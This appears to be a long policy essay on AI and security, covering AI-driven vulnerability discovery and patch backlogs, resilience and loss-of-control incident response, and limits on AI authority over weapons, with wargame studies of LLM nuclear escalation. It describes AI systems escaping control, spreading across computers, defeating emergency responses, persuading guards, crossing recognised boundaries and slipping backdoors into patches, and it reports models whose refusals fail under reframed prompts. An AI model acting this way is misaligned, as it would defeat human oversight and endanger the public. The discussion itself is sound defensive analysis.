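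Finding flaws faster with AI can leave defenders worse off, because attackers find them faster too. In a hypothetical program with 1,000 flaws, attackers can find 5%, or 50. A new AI model lets them find half. Defenders use the same model to find 900 flaws but have time to fix only 100. That leaves 900 in the program, and attackers can find half of those, or 450. Defenders would have to fix all 900 flaws they found to bring the number attackers can find back to 50.

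Defenders' discoveries can also reach attackers directly. Someone may leak a report before the fix is ready, and the fix itself reveals the flaw, since anyone can compare the old code with the new. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) describes Google's finding that at least one hacking operation no longer needs a human to turn a newly released fix into a working attack. Attackers may therefore exploit a flaw after its fix is released but before everyone has installed it.

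### What AI has found

The US military research agency DARPA tested the first three steps in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. In the final, seven teams' systems had to find and fix software flaws without human help. The organisers planted 70 flaws in 54 million lines of code, and DARPA reports that the systems found 54 and fixed 43. They took 45 minutes and cost about $152 per task on average. Elsewhere DARPA gives success rates of 86% for finding flaws and 68% for fixing them, up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal. The final's rates imply a total of 63 flaws rather than 70, so the organisers may have left seven out of that calculation.

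The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C programs. According to CyberScoop, they fixed 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C ones. This is a serious gap, because much of the software that runs operating systems and network equipment is written in C. After the final, the teams competed for prizes for finding flaws in software that people use. By March 2026 they had found 83 in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and won $830,000 of the $1.4 million available, Cybersecurity Dive reports. The contest is good evidence that finding flaws has become cheap, but the competitors did not have to persuade organisations such as hospitals to install the fixes.

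Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for security flaws, had found its first real one by November 2024, in the widely used database program SQLite. SecurityWeek notes that the affected version had not yet been released, so no users were at risk. In 2025 Big Sleep found another SQLite flaw that only attackers knew about. Google's *A summer of security* says that intelligence about the attackers pointed the agent towards the flaw, and that Google stopped the attack before it happened. Outsiders can't easily check that claim, but the case suggests that looking first for flaws attackers are about to use is a good use of limited capacity.

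### Early access for defenders

Anthropic made the largest such effort in April 2026, when it gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to use the adaptation buffer by letting defenders search their software for flaws before attackers had an equally capable model. After a month the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

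In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Its Cyber Verification Program also lets security professionals use its models without some of the safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within six to 12 months. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the strongest tools, which about 200 organisations had at the time.

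Anthropic has also searched for vulnerabilities in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. The table compares its totals for 22 May with those it published on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) relayed the May totals to a security mailing list.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
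| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day in this period, and maintainers fixed about three a day. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if no new reports arrived. Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them, which left a queue much longer than the backlog.

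The backlog may be smaller than these figures suggest. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without outside review, so some will be wrong, and it can miss fixes that maintainers don't announce. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) covers a more critical count by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. Of the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger, he classed 1,654 as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn, and he could find only 217 that were fixed. Anthropic's higher count of fixes may include some it hasn't yet made public. On either count, most of the reported flaws remained open.

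### Where the chain is slow

Anthropic named human review as its bottleneck, so in October it introduced OSS Scanner, a free service that sends the model's findings directly to maintainers who ask for them. Testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were genuine duplicates and one was invalid. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, had worse results with the reports he got through Glasswing. He examined 34 of the 45 and concluded that 19 described no vulnerability. Programmers have examined curl closely for years, so it may have few easy flaws left to find. Still, OSS Scanner moves the checking to maintainers who were already short of time, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

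People who receive reports of software flaws fix them faster when they own the code and have paid staff. Companies using another Anthropic tool fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, which Anthropic says was largely because they were working on their own software. Open-source maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found. Paying more people to check reports and write fixes for open-source projects would therefore probably do more good at present than building another model that finds flaws.

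Developers used to have some time to release a fix. By convention, researchers keep a flaw secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a fix if one comes sooner. That works only while nobody else finds the flaw. The maintainers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, say that different researchers have independently found several flaws that AI tools had already identified. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the maintainers will now release fixes more often instead of in batches. It also reports that details of a Java flaw leaked in November before the planned date, and Java's developers had to publish fixes the same afternoon.

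Installing fixes may be the hardest step to speed up. Microsoft shipped an average of more than 460 security fixes a month in the first 11 months of 2026, up from about 100 a month in 2025. Administrators have to test fixes before installing them, because a faulty fix can shut down a hospital just as an attack can. They can start with the flaws that attackers are known to be using, which were only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 catalogued in 2026. But they can't prioritize a flaw this way until attacks have begun. Suspected Chinese spies used a flaw in VMware's vCenter, which manages companies' virtual machines, for more than two months before a fix was available.

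Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, now lets paying customers install fixes written by AI agents before its engineers have finished reviewing them. This gets fixes to customers sooner but removes a check on the AI. A faulty or malicious agent could add a backdoor to thousands of computers while appearing to repair them.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute has measured how well the same models attack a simulated corporate network it built, called The Last Ones. An intruder must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the April version of Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in three of 10 attempts and completed 22 on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

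In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the simulation The Last Ones in six of 10 attempts, more than the April version had. With so few attempts, if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still do this much better nearly a fifth of the time. But the newer version also finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of 10 attempts. OpenAI had therefore matched the April version of Mythos Preview on this test within weeks, much sooner than the six to 12 months that Anthropic predicted for many developers.

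Like those in the institute's tests of open-weight models, these networks had no active defenders. They were also small, and the model started with access to them and faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform against a well-protected company. The institute recommends ordinary precautions such as regular updates, strict access controls and good logs. Access controls and logs also help against flaws that nobody has found or fixed yet.

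Defenders can also slow an intruder down. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models layered defences and finds that the risk of a breach depends heavily on whether attackers get past a layer faster than defenders detect them. Suppose an intruder faces five layers and has an even chance of passing each one undetected. The chance of passing all five is 3%. If AI makes the intruder faster and raises the chance at each layer to two in three, the overall chance rises to 13%. If defenders then limit the speed of data transfers and require human approval for risky actions, and this lowers the chance at each layer to one in three, the overall chance falls to 0.4%.

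### How the balance changes as both sides invest

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, ask what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more in a conflict. In their simple models of cyberattacks and ground invasions, extra investment by both sides favours the attacker when investment levels are low and the defender when they are high.

For software, the reason is that an attacker needs only one open flaw, but a program that doesn't change has a limited number of them. Say it has N flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p. Defenders immediately fix what they find. The attacker can then expect to have

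N × p × (1 − p)

usable flaws. With 10 flaws in the program, the results are as follows:

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws expected | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 9% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 94% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 9% |

When both sides search very little, the attacker seldom finds anything. As they search more, the attacker starts to find flaws that the defender has missed, but eventually the defender misses almost none. If AI takes both sides from finding 1% of the flaws to finding 99%, the program ends up as safe as it began but is much more dangerous in between. Anthropic similarly expects software to be much safer in the end, with new risks in the meantime.

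The argument depends on conditions that may not hold, given the patching figures. If attackers find 90% of the flaws and defenders fix only 20%, attackers have 7.2 usable flaws, far more than at any point in the table. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that the defender's advantage appears only if companies invest in defence. Large technology companies do, but a small hospital or a town's water utility may not. New features can also add flaws, although AI checks before release could catch many of them.

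Old equipment may never become secure. In November SonicWall told customers to replace an older generation of its firewalls immediately. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* predicts that attackers will concentrate on old software if defenders can find its flaws but can't reliably fix them. It suggests using AI to block malicious traffic before it reaches such software, and notes that defenders have an advantage because one discovery can protect everybody who uses the same program.

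### Why biology is harder

Medical defences take longer to deploy than software fixes, which can reach a million computers overnight. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and one company had designed its vaccine within days. Trials and manufacturing took most of the year, and Britain began vaccinating the public in December. AI could shorten the design stage further, but this would save little time because design was already the fastest step.

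Delay also does more harm in an epidemic. If infections double every five days, they grow about a millionfold in 100 days without countermeasures. A new virus may spread for weeks while doctors mistake it for flu. Early detection, for example by testing sewage for unfamiliar genetic material, can let countermeasures start several doublings sooner, but continuous testing requires a network of laboratories.

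Companies that sell synthetic DNA can stop some attacks earlier by comparing orders with the genes of known pathogens. If 90% of suppliers screen their orders, the risk falls by less than 90%, because an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't. An attacker may also split an order among several companies, or use AI to design a sequence that doesn't resemble the genes of any known pathogen. Screening therefore needs common rules and regular updates as well as good software.

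The defender's advantage in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model may never arrive in biology, because doctors can't remove every weakness that a pathogen might exploit in the way that programmers can rewrite a faulty program. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable model of proteins may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage. One study is thin evidence, but it is consistent with the difference in timing.

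Better ventilation, air filters and protective masks avoid much of this problem because they work even against unidentified pathogens, much as access controls on a computer network work against unidentified threats. Fitting them to enough buildings would take years, which is a reason to start before a threat appears.

### Limits of defence

Defence may have to succeed in every field where AI could cause a catastrophe. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a world with light regulation and rapid development of defences, and expresses doubt that the defences would be good enough in all the relevant domains. A state or a hostile AI system that was blocked by secure computers could use a biological attack instead. This is a strong objection to relying on defence alone, but a weaker one to defence as a security factor, because many criminals can carry out only one kind of attack,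 and good security might stop them.

Many defensive tools are also useful for attack. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which maintains widely used encryption software, says that a flaw report is especially helpful when it includes a working attack, because an engineer can check it immediately. But a thief who got into the engineer's email could use that attack just as quickly. Anthropic's list of unfixed flaws is an even better target, and the company publishes only cryptographic hashes of most entries. In June, Anthropic said it had no safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse of AI models that can find such flaws while allowing legitimate security work, and that it knew of no other developer that did.

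*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that finding ways to shift the advantage towards defenders is probably more useful than working out which side has it. With AI models that find software flaws, much depends on whether maintainers get access before criminals do and use that time to fix the flaws.

Widespread use of one defensive model creates a common-cause failure, because everyone who relies on it will miss any kind of flaw it fails to detect. Banks that share one defensive system face the same danger. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that took part in Glasswing, recommends finding flaws with one model and confirming them with another. This helps only if the models have different weaknesses, and they may not if developers train them on similar data. Tools with access to many computers are also valuable to intruders. In November attackers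 were exploiting a flaw in Puppet, a program that administrators use to manage large numbers of computers.

Technical defence protects least against a power grab by the people who own it. A system that monitors a country's networks for intruders can also monitor journalists and opposition parties, and secure computers also protect a dictator's data. Unchained quotes Buterin objecting to plans for saving the world that depend on "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". Early access raises some of the same concern, because one company chose which 200 or so organisations could use its best defensive tool. A government can also cut off access to such a tool. Anthropic has announced that the US government ordered it to suspend all access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

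Buterin's answer is decentralisation, but giving everyone the model that is best at finding security flaws would also give it to criminals. It would be safer to have several competing suppliers and let an independent body decide who qualifies for access. Hospitals and opposition parties could then get protection without needing approval from a company or government that might have reasons to refuse them.

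## Society's ability to withstand and recover from AI-caused harm

Some attacks and faults will get past every safeguard. Resilience limits the damage they cause and speeds recovery. A hospital with a working generator can keep its patients alive whether a storm, a criminal, a foreign army or a faulty AI system caused the blackout.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that damaging AI incidents may become a normal part of life. It draws on Charles Perrow's theory that accidents are inevitable in systems that have unpredictably interacting parts and leave little time to correct errors. Many power networks and supply chains already fit that description, and companies are now adding AI agents to them.

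Resilience helps most against accidents and misuse. It may also make war less likely, because a country that can restore its electricity quickly is a less tempting target and has less reason to retaliate in a hurry. If humans lose control of AI, resilience makes drastic shutdowns easier to endure. Its effect on power grabs is mixed, because quick recovery deprives a would-be dictator of a crisis to exploit, but the emergency powers that speed recovery can also help him.

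### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues assume that a dangerous AI capability exists and has spread. Harm then develops in three stages: someone uses the capability, that use causes an initial harm, and the initial harm has wider effects. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or more costly, defence keeps the use from causing the initial harm, and remedy limits the wider effects. Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" for society's capacity to do all three, but this section uses the word more narrowly, mostly for remedy.

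The table applies their framework to an invented attack, in which terrorists use an AI model to break into a regional electricity company.

| Time | What happens | What limits the harm | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks before | The terrorists look for a way in | Police cooperation across borders; monitoring for intruders | Avoid |
| First fault | They reach the control system and open switches | Repaired software; separate networks that confine them to part of the grid | Defend |
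| First minutes | A million people lose power | Generators at hospitals and waterworks | Remedy |
| Next few hours | Engineers disconnect infected computers and operate switches by hand | Staff who have practised this | Remedy |
| Rest of the first day | Engineers restart power stations and reconnect one district at a time | Stations that can start without outside power; a rehearsed order of reconnection | Remedy |
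| Following weeks | The company rebuilds its control system and customers claim losses | Offline backups; a compensation scheme | Remedy |

If engineers reconnect people at a steady rate over 24 hours, the average person waits 12 hours, and the region loses 12 million person-hours of electricity. Separate networks that halved the number of people affected would cut the loss to 6 million, and drills that also halved the recovery time would cut it to 3 million.

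Some harm occurs only past a threshold. A hospital with fuel for 48 hours gets through a 40-hour blackout without losing power, but in a 60-hour blackout it loses power for 12 hours. Shortening the longer blackout by a fifth would prevent that loss of power, as would 12 more hours of fuel.

The framework also covers attacks on elections. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that if fabricated media deceive enough voters, a government could in extreme cases rerun the election, as Malawi did in 2020. This could undo a power grab early, but only if courts are independent enough to order a new vote and officials obey them.

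Bernardi and colleagues present these measures as examples and make no claim about how well they work.

### What the International AI Safety Report found

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) groups resilience measures by four functions. Its definition of resilience is broader than the one used here because it includes resisting a shock before it happens.

| Function | Biological attack | Cyberattack |
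|---|---|---|
| Resist | Screening of synthetic DNA orders | Multifactor authentication |
| Absorb | Contact tracing and quarantine | Isolating infected systems while backups keep critical services running |
| Recover | Stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics | Restoring data from offline copies |
| Adapt | Stronger international biosecurity rules | Incident reports that improve later defences |

Preparation in one sector can fail because of weakness in another. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because road and rail disruption kept airline staff from getting to work. A hospital's generator depends on fuel deliveries, and the fuel company may depend on a network that attackers have disabled. Backups that share a supplier with the main system can fail from the same cause.

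Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence that most of these measures work against AI-related harm. Organisations have long experience responding to cyberattacks, but tools for detecting AI-generated content are still immature. Most of the examples come from disasters that did not involve AI. This is less of a problem for backup generators, which work the same way whatever caused the blackout, but education about AI-generated media may be more or less useful depending on how convincing the fakes become.

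### Who pays for it

Spending specifically on resilience to AI is small. Bengio and colleagues list the main commitments as of February 2026:

- The UK AI Security Institute offered grants of up to £200,000 each, and up to £4 million in total, for projects that protect societal systems.
- Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million Societal Resilience Fund, which supports work such as marking AI-generated media and public education.
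- OpenAI committed $50 million to AI literacy, community innovation and economic opportunity.
- Anthropic announced $10 million for research and policy ideas on AI's economic effects.
- The OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion to several causes, of which technical work on resilience is only one.

By comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the neglect because it leaves out what countries already spend on hospitals, emergency services and spare grid equipment, which would help after an AI incident.

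Companies underinvest in resilience because much of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a $10 million set of spare transformers would save an electricity company $4 million in expected losses and its customers $30 million. The company won't buy them unless a regulator requires it, the government helps to pay, or the company is liable for its customers' losses.

Jackson argues that governments have a selfish reason to fund resilience. A country that gains $100 billion from AI but loses $40 billion to incidents ends up behind a slower adopter that gains $90 billion and loses $15 billion. A government that believed this might also feel less pressure to deploy AI first. But the argument assumes that a country loses little by starting late, and someone who expects the first country with very advanced AI to dominate the rest will reject that assumption.

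### Responding to a loss of control

An AI system that has escaped control might try to defeat the emergency response, a possibility that ordinary disaster planning doesn't account for. *AI Emergency Preparedness (2024)* examined the US government's ability to detect and respond to urgent AI threats, including loss of control, and later papers describe the response in more detail.

Society can't respond to AI-caused harm until someone notices it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) finds no consensus on which warning signs matter most. Detection relies mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, which can miss modified copies of open-weight models. Delay can make an incident much harder to contain. If an escaped system doubled the number of computers it ran on every six hours, it would be on 256 times as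 many after two days.

An emergency response also requires someone with the authority to act. Somani and colleagues report that there are no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger such a response. They recommend that developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly, and that governments consider making incident reports mandatory. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk (2025)* reports that China's emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. That listing doesn't settle who may shut down a data centre.

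Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, matches the method of containment to the type of incident. When many AI systems react to one another too fast for people to follow, he recommends circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt stock trading during a crash. Operators can investigate and then reconnect the systems. When a system is working against its operators, he recommends a series of increasingly severe steps, each of which stays in place until responders have confirmed that it is safe to lift it:

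- isolating the system within a single data centre;
- shutting down groups of data centres or parts of the network;
- shutting down power and factories, which he expects would cause a catastrophe of its own.

Circuit breakers work less well against the danger of gradual dependence on AI over many years, because there may be no sudden change to trigger them.

Containment can kill people by interrupting supplies of food, water and medicine, so the response has to maintain those supplies. Gruetzemacher argues that better preparation would also make leaders more willing to act in time, because it would lower the cost of a shutdown. Suppose a shutdown would cost $100 billion and would prevent $1 trillion of damage if the alarm is real. On cost alone, it is worthwhile if the chance of a real emergency is above 10%. If food stocks and backup power halved the cost, it would be worthwhile above 5%.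 The drawback is that there would be more shutdowns over false alarms, since a government that always acted at exactly 5% would be wrong 19 times out of 20.

Before restoring networks and electricity, responders must make sure that the AI system can't resume operating. Engineers can bring computers back in a restricted mode while they check them. Gruetzemacher would also judge a recovery by whether people remain free to change course later, so a recovery that restored electricity but left a small group in charge would be inadequate.

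### Bounded and strict loss of control

Response plans are useful only if people can still regain control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish three degrees of severity:

- A deviation causes some harm but is easy to contain. They put its upper limit at about $1.4 billion of damage, based on a threshold that US agencies used for national-level events.
- A bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
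- A strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

The attack on Hugging Face would probably count as a deviation, since it ended within days without damage on the scale of $1.4 billion.

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate their economic damage; eight of these were bounded and four were strict. The count reflects what authors chose to describe, so we can't infer that a third of real incidents would be strict. Extinction may also be overrepresented, since its cost is unusually easy to estimate.

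Resilience can't help after a strict loss of control, because either nobody is left to recover or the survivors can never regain control. It can keep a bounded loss of control from becoming strict if people keep control of what the response depends on. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it.

Gruetzemacher thinks engineers could prevent some of these hopeless situations. Robots could stop working unless people regularly authorised them, and power stations could have physical off-switches that no computer can override. Even a system much more intelligent than its designers can't hack a mechanical switch. But it might persuade the person guarding the switch, and the protection would be limited if some countries didn't install it. Gruetzemacher also says experts would need to make a large and continuing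 effort to compile a complete list of such measures.

He thinks building resilience is politically easier than slowing AI development. That may be true of individual measures, but he also reports that no state has acted on existing research into feeding people after a global catastrophe.

### Protection and risk-taking

People who feel protected may take more risks. For example, a shelter against nuclear winter might make war seem less dangerous. Ord argues that such reactions usually cancel only part of the added safety, unless a measure seems much more protective than it is.

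Substantial protection can reduce total damage even if it leads companies to cause more incidents. If resilience halves the damage from each incident and companies respond by causing 30% more incidents, total damage still falls by 35%. Incidents would have to double to cancel the benefit. A weak measure is easier to cancel, since a 25% rise in incidents offsets a 20% cut in damage per incident.

False confidence in a protection can cause more damage than having no protection. If a response plan cuts the damage from each incident by 10% but everyone believes it cuts it by half, they might accept 50% more incidents, and total damage would rise by 35%. Risk-taking is also harder to restrain when a developer profits from a hasty release and the public bears most of the damage.

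The objection that resilience encourages faster deployment is strongest where resilience protects against bounded events but not strict loss of control. Suppose resilience halves the damage from each bounded event, and governments then allow faster deployment, which makes both kinds of event 20% more likely. Expected damage from bounded events still falls by 40%, but for someone worried mainly about extinction, the resilience programme has done harm because it has made strict loss of control more likely. Governments can avoid this by keeping the same testing requirements even as their recovery plans improve.

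### Emergency powers

A government that can disconnect data centres and networks to stop an AI system can also use that power against its critics. During the protests of January 2011, Egypt's government cut off nearly all internet access in the country for about five days. A national response centre would want AI systems that help governments analyse huge flows of data, but Bengio and colleagues warn that these systems could also enable surveillance and social control.

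Emergency powers tend to outlast emergencies. An American president can renew a national emergency every year, and Congress can end it only by passing a measure that the president may veto. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 has lasted more than 45 years. Powers over AI infrastructure should instead expire after a few days unless the legislature votes to extend them. A court or independent inspector should also be able to see the evidence for a shutdown, in private if necessary.

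Much of society's resilience to AI-caused harm doesn't require central command. Hospital generators, local food stocks and offline backups give nobody power over anyone else, so governments should fund these first and reserve emergency powers for what local preparation can't do. Some central authority will still be necessary, because local preparation can't stop an AI system that is spreading between countries.

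### What outages and drills can measure

Past outages show how long recovery takes. In December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating equipment manually. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, operators had reconnected almost everyone by early the next morning.

Restoring service may take longer than fixing the original fault. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update in 78 minutes, but many organisations needed days to recover because staff had to restart machines individually. Regulators should therefore record when customers regain service as well as when engineers fix the fault.

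Average recovery times can hide the most dangerous outages. If nine outages last six hours each and a tenth lasts five days, the average is about 17 hours. A hospital with two days of backup fuel looks safe by that figure but would run out in the tenth outage. The longest recovery times matter more for planning than the average, but there are few of them to learn from.

Drills can measure how long staff take to notice a problem, reach someone with authority and restore data from backups. A perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems, because a backup system that failed 14% of the time would still pass 20 independent drills in a row about 5% of the time. A scripted drill is also a poor test of recovery against an opponent that adapts, so organisers should let a second team interfere, for example by corrupting backups or sending false orders to staff.

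## Limits on AI authority over weapons

No backup or drill can undo a nuclear strike, so deciding in advance what an AI system may do matters more with weapons. A system's authority is what it may do without a person's approval, while its capability is what it is able to do. A model that can plan an air raid but may only send the plan to an officer has capability without authority. A ship's gun that automatically fires at incoming missiles has authority but hardly any intelligence. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines autonomous weapons by their authority, as systems that select and attack targets based on sensor data rather than human input.

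Limiting AI authority over weapons lowers the risk from malfunctions, hijackings, misalignment and illegitimate orders, so it helps even when nobody knows which of these will occur. Suppose an army's drones can't fire until an officer approves each target. If a drone's model mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier, the officer may notice. A hacker who hijacks the model can propose targets but can't fire. A model with goals of its own has to deceive or persuade the officer, and a president who wants to attack parliament has to find officers who will approve it. War also becomes less likely, because fewer strikes happen by mistake.

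A limit on an AI system's authority over weapons works only if the system can't remove it. The attack on Hugging Face showed that agents may cross a boundary they have recognised, so telling a model to ask permission isn't enough. Approval should depend on hardware that the model can't operate, such as a separate firing circuit. Even then, a hostile system could try to do harm in other ways, such as paying people to act for it. These limits therefore probably reduce the risk of accidents more than the risk of loss of control.

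### From sensors to launch

AI could contribute to a nuclear decision long before anyone gives an order.

| Stage | What happens | What AI could do | How an error could spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Satellites and radars look for missiles | Filter and combine signals | It discards the reading that would have exposed a false alarm |
| Warning | Officers judge whether an attack is real | Estimate the probability of an attack | Officers treat a rough estimate as a fact |
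| Options | Planners prepare possible responses | Draft and rank them | It leaves out waiting for confirmation |
| Decision | A leader chooses | Summarise the situation and predict the enemy's reaction | It makes the enemy look certain to strike again |
| Launch | Crews check the order and fire | Send or carry out the order | Missiles leave without a human act |

A promise to keep the decision human covers only the last two stages. A president might read a model's estimate that an attack is 96% likely to be real, then choose freely among three options the model wrote. The president would formally make the decision, but the model would have done much to determine it.

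Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly, weakens human review of weapons decisions. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries mistook two friendly aircraft for missiles and shot them down, killing three people. In the first case, the crew had about a minute to decide. Suppose a system gives bad advice 1% of the time. A reviewer who examines every recommendation and catches 90% of the errors cuts the error rate to 0.1%. If the same reviewer has time to examine only one recommendation in 10 and accepts the rest, the rate is still 0.91%.

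Nuclear decisions leave little time for review. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine can take half as long. After officers have detected and assessed an attack, the president may have less than 10 minutes to decide. AI could lengthen that period by assessing the evidence faster, provided that commanders give the president the time saved and don't use it to launch sooner.

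AI could also catch false alarms. In 1979, data from a training exercise made American warning screens show a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellite and radar data and established within minutes that the sensors had detected nothing. A model might do that check in seconds. But if it relied on the same faulty data as the screens, it would repeat the error and make the false alarm more convincing.

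A government that fears an attack could kill its leaders may feel pressure to launch at the first warning, and some strategists think automating retaliation would ease that pressure by guaranteeing a response. Automation might also deter enemies better. Kenneth Payne of King's College London cites experimental work suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. But nobody could stop a mistaken response. Missile submarines, which are hard to find and destroy, give leaders much of the same reassurance while letting them wait.

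### What language models do in wargames

Experiments offer some evidence about the advice that language models might give. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models in simulations. In each simulation, a single model ran eight imaginary nations for 14 turns, choosing among 27 kinds of action that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. Each model completed 10 simulations in each of three scenarios: one that began peacefully, one with an invasion and one with a cyberattack.

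All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over a simulation. Escalation sometimes rose by more than half in a single turn. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 used them in only 0.2% of its actions in the peaceful scenario, but it took so many actions that this came to more than one nuclear attack per simulation. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear attacks about 7% of the time.

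Those models are now old, and the researchers call their work a proof of concept. They tested only a few variations of the instructions they gave the models, and the imaginary nations had conflicting goals from the start. Their distinction between a model that advises and one that can act is a more lasting contribution. They warn that officials who come to rely on a model's advice may follow it with little thought, which in effect leaves the model in charge.

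In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play the leaders of two nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games, and at least one threatened a strategic strike on the enemy's homeland in 76%. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender.

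Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times in the simulation. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation randomly replaced some actions with more extreme ones to represent accidents. Testing a model in one kind of situation isn't enough. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one.

The rules of the game encouraged escalation, because the side that escalated further in a turn generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. The deadlines were also part of particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario. With only 21 games and no human players for comparison, the 95% figure is a poor estimate of what a model would advise in a real crisis.

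A larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much less nuclear use. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to multiple-choice questions about 151 nuclear policy scenarios. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, but the models threatened it in 8% to 22% of answers.

The two studies' results differ partly because one counts games and the other counts single answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it. The rest of the gap is probably due to different models, rewards for escalation, and pressure that built up over a game.

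The same model often changed its answer when Jensen and colleagues repeated a question. A model gave the same answer in all five attempts on only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% it chose a nuclear option in some attempts and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know whether the model would give the same answer again. Consistency also does not guarantee restraint. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it chose both no escalation and nuclear use more often than any other model.

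The models' choices also varied with the country they advised. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies. The study has no human answers for comparison, but it cites an earlier US–China wargame, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

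A model's advice on whether to launch a weapon can change with the language of the question, and a refusal that depends on the wording is a weak safeguard. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Jensen and colleagues gave nine models the same history of a conflict in a game where launching was always the best move. Some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models had refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part once the researchers presented the choice as a move in an academic game.

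### What governments have promised

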